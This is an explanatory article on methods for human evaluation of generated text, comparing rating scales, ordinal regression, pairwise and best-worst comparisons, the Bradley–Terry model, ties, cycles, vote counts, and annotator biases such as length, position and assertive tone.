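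| Comparison, in the order of the question | Expected | Mean probability that the first is better | Mean rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0%* | −0.82*** |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8%*** | +0.64*** |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0%*** | +0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5%*** | +0.24 |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

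One asterisk marks significance at the 10% level and three at the 1% level, after a correction for multiple tests. The probabilities matched all five expectations, and the ratings matched two.

The gap depends partly on the 10% threshold. At the more usual 5%, the ratings would match three expectations, because Davinci's lead over the human would no longer be significant. The probabilities would match four, because they would no longer separate Ada from the human. The ratings also put the four models in the expected order, though they were inconclusive about Curie and Davinci.

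The expected order of the four GPT-3 models is plausible, because larger models generally wrote better. The expected tie between Davinci and the human writers is much less certain. It rests on a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues in which people couldn't tell Davinci's texts from human ones, but a reader can prefer one of two stories without knowing who wrote it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also truncated any human story that was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. Some human stories may therefore have lost their endings, and the workers may have been right to rate Davinci higher.

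Each probability was also based on more reading than each rating, five stories by each writer rather than a single story. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted the same number of answers from each method, but an answer based on ten stories contains more information than the difference between two ratings of one story each. They calculate that both tests had almost complete statistical power to detect effects of the size they observed, even at a significance threshold of 0.1%. That is hard to reconcile with the results for Curie and Davinci, because differences of that size would very probably have been significant in such a powerful test.

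The wording of the questions may also have favored the probabilities. Questions about two models always named the larger one first. In a separate experiment with images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked every question in both directions, and some workers were more willing to give the better system more than 50% than to give the worse one less than 50%. Removing workers whose two answers added up to more than 110% corrected the imbalance, but the story experiment had no such check. The same tendency in the story experiment would have raised the larger models' figures and reduced the human's lead over Ada. This could explain why, in the probabilities but not in the ratings, Babbage beat Ada by a wider margin (68.8% to 31.2%) than the human did (58% to 42%), even though the human was supposedly as good as Davinci.

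System-level probabilistic assessment avoids the equal-step assumption and the rounding of individual ratings. But it measures how sure annotators are, and they can be very sure of a tiny difference. They also became more certain as they saw more examples, so results are comparable only if everyone reads the same number of examples. Annotators may also use percentages as differently as they use five levels, with one answering 90% where another who is equally confident answers 60%.

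### The defence of means

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, argues that researchers can average five-point ratings without fear of reaching the wrong conclusion. Tests such as the *t*-test require the means, not the individual ratings, to follow a bell curve, and means come close to one with as few as five or ten ratings per group. In a 1960 study that Norman cites, 17 of 20 tests on small samples with various distributions gave error rates between 4% and 7%, where the correct rate was 5%. In Norman's view, unequal steps between ratings only distort the shape of the distribution, and these tests tolerate that.

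This answers the worry that five-point ratings are too lumpy for a *t*-test, but not the problem shown by the example of X and Y. If two systems have the same distribution of quality, stretching the scale unevenly leaves their means equal, so the test won't produce many false positives. But if one system is erratic and the other consistent, stretching can change which has the higher mean, however large the sample. Williams, in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, traces the objection to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was concerned with what the numbers measure.

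Norman also argues that adding up many items produces an interval scale even if each item is ordinal. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) disagree. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, they find that averaging several ordinal items doesn't even reduce the errors. Even if Norman is right, his argument doesn't apply to a single five-point rating of overall quality, because there is only one item.

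### Ordinal regression

Liddell and Kruschke checked three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data had treated the levels as equally spaced. They show that this can produce false alarms, missed differences and reversed rankings. They recommend ordinal regression, which estimates the cut points from the ratings. With effects for annotators and texts, one common version is

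*P*(rating ≤ *k*) = Φ(τₖ − *s* − *a* − *t*)

where τₖ is the cut point between level *k* and the next, *s* is the effect of the system, *a* the annotator's leniency and *t* the effect of the particular text. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A better system or a more lenient annotator makes low ratings less likely. Like the Rasch model, this separates severity from quality. A fuller version can allow for annotators who favour one system.

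An ordinal model can reverse the ranking given by mean ratings if it also estimates how much each system's quality varies. Suppose the cut points are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. System P's texts have an average quality of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 2, and system Q's have an average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. P is better on average, but its mean rating is 4.13 and Q's is 4.48, because no text can be rated above 5 and so P's best texts can't make up for its worst. With enough ratings, the model would rank P higher. But the ratings don't show how good the texts rated 5 were. The model's estimate relies on the assumption that quality follows a bell curve, and it is wrong if P's best texts are only slightly above the top cut point. Kaiser and Lepinteur note that ordinal models share much of the weakness of means for this reason.

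If systems differ only in average quality, and not in how much their quality varies, the better system is more likely to reach any given level of the scale, so it should have the higher mean however the levels are spaced. The advantage of ordinal regression is then its greater sensitivity to small differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, ran simulations based on six sets of real ratings of generated text. Ordinal regression with 50 texts per system found true differences about as often as regression that treated the steps as equal did with 100. But they generated the simulated ratings from an ordinal model, which gave ordinal regression an advantage it may not have with real annotators.

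Treating the steps between ratings as equal, rather than using only their order, often doesn't change the direction of a result. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how well short labels fitted concepts. Labels from the researchers' automatic pipeline averaged 3.98, and human labels averaged 3.50. An equal-step analysis put the pipeline 0.47 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.65. In an ordinal analysis, the pipeline labels' odds of reaching any given rating were 2.38 times those of the human labels, with an interval from 1.23 to 4.01. Both analyses favour the pipeline, but the ordinal interval comes closer to no difference (a ratio of 1).

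Researchers have since built ordinal regression into tools for testing model judges. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) suggest inspecting the estimated cut points to see how evenly spaced the levels are, which partly tests the assumption behind averaging. But Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) say in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards still routinely average such scores as if the levels were evenly spaced.

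Ordinal regression also needs ratings that vary. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), annotators rating summaries for repetition mostly gave the top rating of 7, and it was hard to tell the systems apart with ordinal regression.

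## Why is overall quality judged by comparison, and how do choices become scores?

Annotators who give two texts the same rating may still prefer one of them. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) reports that Amazon noticed this in the Alexa Prize, its chatbot competition, where users gave several conversations the same score but had a clear order of preference among them. In the paper's sample of 3,608 conversations with one chatbot, 44% had the top score of 5. A comparison can show which of these top-rated conversations people prefer.

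Overall quality is especially hard to divide into levels. A guide can define levels of accuracy by the number of factual errors, but a summary's overall quality also depends on its style, length and coverage, and nobody has agreed which combinations of these deserve a 4. An annotator can pick the better of two summaries without deciding which score each deserves. As Liang and colleagues point out, she also doesn't have to keep her standard consistent from one text to the next.

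An annotator's strictness does not affect her choice between two texts, because annotators who rank the texts the same way pick the same one even if they set different thresholds for each rating. Researchers can therefore pool these choices without assuming that rating levels are evenly spaced or that annotators share a scale.

Comparing can also be quicker and more accurate than scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had 100 crowd workers do each of seven tasks. Some workers answered with numbers, and others saw two items and chose the one with the larger number. Workers who estimated distances between cities put 46% of the pairs in the wrong order, against 17% for workers who compared the distances directly. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, the task most like judging generated text. Taglines have no correct scores,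 so the researchers measured how often workers contradicted each other, and found rates of 31% with ratings and 29% with comparisons. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, probably partly because workers gave one answer per pair instead of one per item.

Each comparison has only two possible answers, so it carries less information than a precise score. Shah and colleagues show that comparisons give better estimates than scores only if their noise is low enough, and they advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. That advice is hard to follow for overall quality, which has no known answers.

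Ratings from annotators with unknown standards still carry some information, as Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Suppose a lenient annotator adds a point to a text's true quality and a strict one subtracts a point. Text X has a quality of 6.5 and text Y 6.2, and each annotator rates one of them, assigned at random. Either X gets 7.5 and Y gets 5.2, or X gets 5.5 and Y gets 7.2. The gap is larger when the better text is ahead (2.3 points against 1.7). A rule that picks the higher-scoring text more often when the gap is larger will therefore be right more than half the time, whatever the annotators' scales. But the advantage can be tiny. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, the rule picks X 51.7% of the time, whereas either annotator would pick X every time if she saw both texts.

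### What the case assumes

Comparing summaries cancels out differences in how strict annotators are, but not their disagreements about what matters. One annotator may prefer summary B because it is accurate, while another may prefer summary C because it reads well. The wording of the question can also change the ranking. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, had professional proofreaders rank three systems' summaries of the same news articles. In one set of 100 articles, the open model StableLM beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons when proofreaders were asked which summary they preferred in general, and in 76% when they were asked which best captured the main details.

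Who makes the comparison also matters. When two researchers compared pairs of the Alexa conversations, their choices contradicted the users' own ratings in about a third of the pairs. The contradictions fell from 45% of pairs whose ratings were one level apart to 16% of pairs four levels apart. Liang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to noise in the users' ratings, and the two researchers agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83). But the users had taken part in the conversations, while the researchers had only read them, so the results don't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the judge.

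Annotators must also notice the difference between the texts. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the texts are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If nobody checks the closing date of the bridge, annotators may split evenly between summaries A and C, as they would if the two were equally good. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

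### The Bradley–Terry model

A system's win rate depends on its opponents, so a mediocre system can win 75% of its comparisons against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating the strength of all the systems together. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had proposed it in 1929, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes. If system *i* has strength πᵢ,

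*P*(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose the systems that wrote summaries A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. System A then beats B in 3/(3 + 2) = 60% of comparisons and C in 75%, and B beats C in 67%. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same win rates.

The model can also estimate the result of a comparison that nobody has made. A's odds against B are 3 to 2, and B's odds against C are 2 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 1 for A against C, or a win rate of 75%. This works as long as a chain of comparisons connects the two systems.

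Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, *s* = ln π, so that a difference between two scores determines the win rate:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

The three scores here are 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two anonymous models, reports scores on a stretched version of this scale.

The estimated scores are the values that make the observed votes most probable. With these scores, each system's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. The formula can include other influences on the vote. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI systems that analyse data, adds a term for an answer's position, so that users' preference for one position doesn't count as a system's strength.

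### From two options to three

For a best-of-three choice, the model needs one more assumption. Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959, holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is offered. A must therefore remain 3 to 2 ahead of B when C is added. The only shares that preserve all the odds are proportional to the strengths:

*P*(*i* is chosen) = πᵢ / (π_A + π_B + π_C)

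| System | Strength | Share of best-of-three choices | Pairwise win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50% | 60% against B, 75% against C |
| B | 2 | 33% | 40% against A, 67% against C |
| C | 1 | 17% | 25% against A, 33% against B |

A 50% share is a clear lead among three systems, where guessing would give each 33%, but a tie between two. The axiom can fail, for example when two of the texts are almost identical.

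### What one answer reveals

| Task | Possible answers | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of three | 3 | Two of the three pairs |
| Pick the best and the worst | 6 | The full order |
| Rate all three from 1 to 5 | 125 | The order, unless ratings tie, and the distances in the annotator's own levels |

The two results from a best-of-three choice are not independent, because if the annotator misreads the summary she picks, both may be wrong. Asking for the worst summary as well gives a result for the remaining pair.

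Choosing the best and worst items in a set is known as best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991. Annotators usually see four items at a time. If they pick A as best and D as worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two answers settle five of the six pairs. An item's score is the share of times annotators pick it as best minus the share of times they pick it as worst. Suppose an annotator picks the best of three summaries according to Luce's formula, and then the better of the other two according to the Bradley–Terry model. System A would be best 50% of the time and worst 15%, for a score of 0.35. B would score 0.07 and C −0.42.

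Best-worst scaling saves the most work when there are many items. Comparing every pair of 100 words takes 4,950 comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, cite evidence that 1.5N to 2N sets of four are enough for N items, or 150 to 200 sets for 100 words. Summaries of different articles are harder to compare than words, so evaluators of generated text normally compare a few systems' outputs for the same prompt.

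### GPT-3 and two older summarisers

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) used such a design to test whether a general language model could beat specialised summarisers. The study used 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. For each article, three crowd workers saw three summaries, one each from GPT-3, BRIO (trained on existing news summaries) and T0 (trained on many tasks, including summarisation). The workers picked the best and the worst, and could pick more than one summary for either.

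Goyal and colleagues deliberately left quality undefined to avoid imposing their own idea of a good summary. They asked workers which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. But they also told workers to check the facts and vote down inaccurate summaries, so the workers weren't entirely free to decide what mattered.

The table gives the share of articles for which a majority picked each system.

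| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3 won clearly on both sets, although it scored about seven points lower than the specialised systems on a version of ROUGE. Asking workers to pick the worst summary was also useful. On the BBC articles, T0 was only 10 points ahead of BRIO in best votes, but BRIO was voted worst almost twice as often. Workers often said its summaries were misleading or wrong.

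GPT-3 won all three workers' votes on fewer than 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues conclude that different readers value different properties, and the workers' written reasons support this. The votes alone are weaker evidence, because a moderate preference would produce few unanimous votes even if all the readers had the same taste. For example, if every worker had a 55% chance of picking GPT-3 on any article, it would win a majority on 57% of articles but all three votes on only 17%.

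### Ties

Researchers who allow ties have to decide how to count them. A common method is to count a tie as half a win for each system. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) does this with votes on systems that process speech. Counting ties this way pulls win rates towards 50%. If A wins 48% of comparisons, B wins 32% and 20% are ties, A wins 60% of the decisive votes (those with a winner), but its win rate is 58% when ties count as half.

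Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability. In Davidson's version, from 1970,

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where ν sets how common ties are. With strengths of 3 and 2 and a ν of 0.5, this gives the percentages above, and A's odds against B are still 3 to 2. In Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, annotators report a tie when the difference is too small to notice:

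*P*(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ)

With a θ of 1.5, A wins 50% of votes, B wins 31% and 19% are ties. A's odds among decisive votes have risen to 1.6 to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson's model satisfies Luce's axiom but Rao and Kupper's does not.

Both versions make ties most likely between systems of similar strength. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in 106,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, models with similar scores tied hardly more often than models with very different scores. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where both models may give the right answer. In this and two other sets of Chatbot Arena votes, each with 30–40% ties, leaving the scores unchanged after ties improved predictions of later votes, including ties,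 by about 1–3%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a tie is often better evidence about the prompt than about the models.

### Cycles

The Bradley–Terry model places all systems on one line, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the systems, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A single annotator can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different properties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that this happens when answers excel at different things, such as brevity or style.

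If three systems form a cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time, the model gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It can also rank systems wrongly when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, A is the best system and C the worst. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are easier to notice next to B. With 100 votes per pair, A has 120 wins and B has 128. When every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks systems by total wins, so it puts B first even though A beats B.

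Such cycles seem to be weak in practice. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it, and noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant, but the votes came from many users and prompts, and combining such votes can itself create cycles.

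Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, also found many cycles among models on Chatbot Arena, some of which may be noise. A Bradley–Terry ranking of 46 models agreed with 62.6% of the votes. Choosing the majority's preference in each pair, even where the majorities form a cycle, would have raised this to only 63.7%. Ranking the models in a single order therefore lowered agreement by at most about one percentage point.

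### How many votes are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to show that one system is better than another, using the usual 5% significance level. She also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the true win rate is *p*, the number of independent decisive votes she needs is approximately

*n* = (0.98 + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Decisive votes needed |
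|---|---|
| 51% | about 19,600 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 75% | about 30 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Ties raise the number further. If 35% of votes are ties, getting 780 decisive ones takes 1,200. Votes on the same article also tend to agree, so they provide less information than votes on different articles. Goyal and colleagues had 300 sets of votes for each news source but only 100 articles. If votes on the same article have a correlation of 0.3, 300 votes provide about as much information as 190 independent ones.

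Best-of-three choices need fewer answers than pairwise comparisons but more reading. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, separate pairwise studies need about 195 comparisons for A and B, 70 for B and C, and 30 for A and C, or 295 in total. If Luce's axiom holds, about 235 best-of-three choices are enough for all three pairs, but annotators would read about 700 texts instead of 590.

In recent work, Shaib and colleagues report reliable results with far fewer judgments. They drew 1,000 random sets of 50 articles from each of their sets of 100, and the preferred system never changed. With 25 articles, it changed in a few comparisons. But the smaller sets came from the same 100 articles, so the test only shows how well half of the articles predict the result for all of them. The stability is also surprising, because StableLM's win rate against FlanT5 was only 54% on one dataset, and chance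 alone should have reversed a lead that small in dozens of the 1,000 sets.

A researcher can also save votes by stopping once the winner is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every vote would raise the chance of a false alarm, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a running bet. Each system starts with a stake of 1, which grows by, for example, 20% when the system wins a vote and shrinks by 20% when it loses. Voting stops when either stake reaches 20, which keeps the chance of naming the wrong winner below 5%. This takes roughly 150 votes on average at a true win rate of 60%, and about 25 at a win rate of 75% with larger bets. The researcher can then use the votes saved on lopsided pairs for close ones.

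They combined this rule with a sorting procedure that skips unnecessary pairs, and tested it on existing votes from Chatbot Arena. With about 10% of the votes in one dataset, their ranking of 46 models agreed with 61.0% of all the votes, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on every vote. With 22% of the votes in a smaller dataset of 19 models, agreement was 59.3%, compared with 59.8% for Bradley–Terry. They also had a language model select the prompts most likely to separate two systems, but this helped only a little. It reduced the number of votes needed, compared with random selection, in 57% of trials.

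These savings apply to finding the better system, not to measuring how much better it is. An observed win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 independent votes and about 7 with 195. Shaib and colleagues also found that the size of a preference varied considerably between their smaller sets, even when the winner stayed the same.

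## Which biases does comparison keep, add or hide?

An annotator who picks the best of several summaries still has to decide what "best" means, even though she doesn't have to decide what separates a 4 from a 3. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, asked 51 people, nearly all of them technical users, how they judge the answers of language models. Correctness was named by 92%, clarity by 59% and fit with their own way of working by 41%. Two such users can agree that two answers are correct and still prefer different ones.

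Itzhak and colleagues also had language models compare two systems' code while playing imaginary users. On the same prompts, one system won 3% of the comparisons when the judges played a beginner and 91% when they played an advanced programmer. Real users may differ less than these exaggerated ones, but a question as open as "Which is better?" allows for disagreements this large.

Comparison keeps any preference that pushes annotators towards one of the texts, such as a liking for long answers. It may also add errors, for example if annotators favour the text on the left, and it hides how good each text is in absolute terms.

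### Length, fluency and a confident tone

Comparison cancels out an annotator's severity but not a preference for length, fluency or a confident tone, because such a preference raises the annotator's opinion only of the texts with more of that quality.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how such preferences affect human judgments. Crowd workers saw two texts written for the same prompt and rated each from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group of workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. Both groups judged each text separately, but with the other in view.

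In the first experiment, with 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source did. General impressions also affected the error marks. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in responses to a different prompt, workers marked more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request.

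In the second experiment, hidden instructions made five models write more cautiously or more assertively. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the 1,500 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
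| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The error rate workers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones (2.2% against 24.6%). The instructions had told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 texts covered five conditions, with about 60 in each, but the gap for assertive texts is too large to be an accident of sampling.

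Workers also rated the assertive texts slightly higher overall than texts written without a special instruction, and the cautious texts lowest. Assertiveness, as rated by a third group, correlated at 0.68 with overall quality. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, since readers may also find a text more assertive because it is good. Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make the texts shorter.

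Checking for errors first changed the overall score. Workers who marked errors gave overall ratings that were more closely related to almost every type of error than the ratings of workers who hadn't looked for errors. The check also changed which model came first, though the differences were small. Falcon led MPT by 3.79 to 3.76 without the check and trailed it by 3.66 to 3.77 with the check. Falcon's texts misrepresented the source or went off topic more often. An error check can correct hasty impressions, but the list of errors also influences what annotators care about. Researchers who want to know both what readers like and whether the facts are right should give the two tasks to different people. The fact-checkers also need enough knowledge and time, since Hosking and colleagues' workers missed most errors even when the task was to find them.

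More recent studies confirm that people often miss errors. In a 2025 study, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer from each pair of long answers. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average, and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. They therefore preferred the answer with the planted errors in about one pair in five.

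Longer answers don't necessarily hide errors better. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people, mostly professionals, judged whether a model had answered reasoning questions correctly. They spotted an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when these were short, 54% when medium-length and 31% when long. However, the longest answer had only 150 words. Also, only seven answers were wrong, so one or two unusually hard questions could have produced the pattern.

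The largest samples on whether people prefer longer answers come from public voting sites. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from Chatbot Arena on models that search the web. When one answer was longer by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its odds of winning were about 40% higher, but only about 17% higher on questions that asked for a simple fact. *SciArena* (2025), on a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found a weaker effect of about 15%, compared with 28% in earlier data from Chatbot Arena. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in length between the texts that people chose and those they rejected, but it had limited texts to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for long-winded ones.

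Votes alone can't show whether length is a bias, because a longer answer may also be more complete. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Longer answers, bold text and a varied vocabulary were all associated with winning. Among shorter answers, a typical difference in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning for the longer one, but among longer answers the increase was only 6%. We would expect this if extra words usually add something useful to a short answer and little to a long one, so some of the preference for length is probably reasonable.

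Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal texts, came closer to this by regenerating the weaker text in 300 comparisons to reverse which of the two was longer.

The evidence on citations is also mixed. Search Arena's users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers whose citations supported the claims. SciArena's users clearly preferred correct citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, but they also strongly favoured longer answers. In at least some settings, people evidently notice unreliable sourcing but are still swayed by length.

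Researchers can reduce the influence of length by comparing texts of similar length. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, picked the three answers closest in length for each question and had annotators compare them in pairs. But a system that normally writes far too much is then judged mainly on its answers of more ordinary length.

### The left and the right

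If one system's text is always on the left, raters who habitually choose the left-hand text make that system look better. There is little evidence on how common such habits are among people. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation evaluation, tested only model judges for position bias, because a person who sees the same pair again in reverse order may remember their first answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the two orders to different people.

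On Compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94% of the votes. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the dataset was balanced by construction, which could produce a nearly even split whether or not users had a position bias. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared the aesthetic quality of items, and the share of choices that went to option A ranged from 52.8% for one expert to 70.0% for another. The experts may have favoured the first option to different degrees, though option A may also have been better more often.

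The usual remedy for position bias is to randomise the order of the texts. Suppose system P's text is better in 75% of comparisons, but annotators decide 40% of all comparisons by choosing the text on the left.

| Where P's text appears | P's win rate |
|---|---|
| Always on the left | 85% |
| Always on the right | 45% |
| On either side at random | 65% |

Random order makes the comparison fair, but P's measured win rate still falls below 75%. P wins three quarters of the comparisons that annotators decide on content but only half of those they decide by position, so its lead looks smaller than it is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the same effect in model judges that saw every pair in both orders. Position decided between 8% and 84% of their verdicts, with a median of 40%. Nothing suggests that attentive people rely on position this much, but tired people might.

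### Differences that catch the eye

When two texts are side by side, an annotator's attention goes to what differs between them, which may not be what matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read while they compared answers. In one case, the prompt asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other claimed that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator focused much of her attention on the odd claim and then chose the answer containing it as more helpful. We can't tell whether the claim caused her choice.

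Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparison makes judges more sensitive to irrelevant differences than rating does. Their judges were four language models, not people. The experiment had three steps:

1. A judge evaluated two answers to the same question, either by choosing between them or by rating each from 1 to 7.
2. Another model rewrote the answer that the judge liked less. It made the answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and even the errors unchanged.
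3. The judge evaluated the pair again.

The preference flipped to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, and in about 9% when they rated them. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

These questions had no correct verdict, and the rewriting may have made some answers clearer, so a flip wasn't necessarily a mistake. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues therefore used prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed these instructions. When both answers followed them all, judges gave both the same rating in 85–93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Judges were also more likely to prefer an answer that broke an instruction if it sounded assertive, and this happened far more with comparisons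 than with ratings.

Ratings may be steadier partly because they are coarse. If an assertive tone raises a judge's opinion of an answer by a third of a point, the rating often stays the same, but the shift can easily decide a close comparison. Coarse ratings also hide small differences that matter, such as the one between summaries A and B of the bridge article.

The experiment tested models, but it gives reason to suspect that human annotators may have the same problem. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone also affects people's ratings, so rating texts instead of comparing them doesn't remove the problem. To find out whether it is worse in comparisons, researchers would have to repeat Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with people. Until then, asking a narrower question seems a sensible precaution. "Which summary gives the right closing date?" leaves less room for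 tone to affect the answer than "Which summary is better?", though instructions alone may not be enough, since the models failed to stick to formatting.

### Choosing between near-equals

Bias matters most when two texts are about equally good, because the annotator has little else to base a choice on. Suppose being longer adds 0.4 to a text's score on the logarithmic scale of the Bradley–Terry model. The longer text would win 60% of comparisons with an equally good text, instead of 50%. A text good enough to win 88% of comparisons without the bonus would win only 92% with it.

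Slight preferences are also less stable than strong ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers on a five-option scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from 29 comparisons.

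A tie option lets annotators avoid such choices, and they often use it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. Bansal and colleagues labelled their option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", and annotators still chose it for 31% of pairs.

But a tie option brings back a cut point. Each annotator has to decide which differences are too small to count, and annotators set this limit differently. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* each called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs ties. Those who used the option more agreed less with the group, which the study attributes to ties hiding real differences. These experts may also have been more honest about pairs that the others decided by guessing. The instructions should therefore define a tie, for example as a pair where the annotator would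 be equally happy to receive either text.

### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose annotators would rate system X's texts 4 on 60% of prompts and 1 on the rest, and system Y's texts 3 on every prompt.

| Share of prompts | X's rating | Y's rating | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | X |
| 40% | 1 | 3 | Y |
| All prompts | 2.8 on average | 3.0 on average | X wins 60% |

X wins most comparisons but has the lower mean, because its losses are twice as large as its wins. It would have to win more than two thirds of the prompts to have the higher mean. Someone who reads every summary and discards the bad ones may still prefer X, but a newspaper that publishes summaries automatically should probably choose Y.

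In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians made 26,804 choices between models' answers to medical questions and also scored answers from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model failed on harmlessness, with a score of −1 or −2, in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these figures don't prove that the first was more dangerous, but a ranking by preference doesn't show either failure rate.

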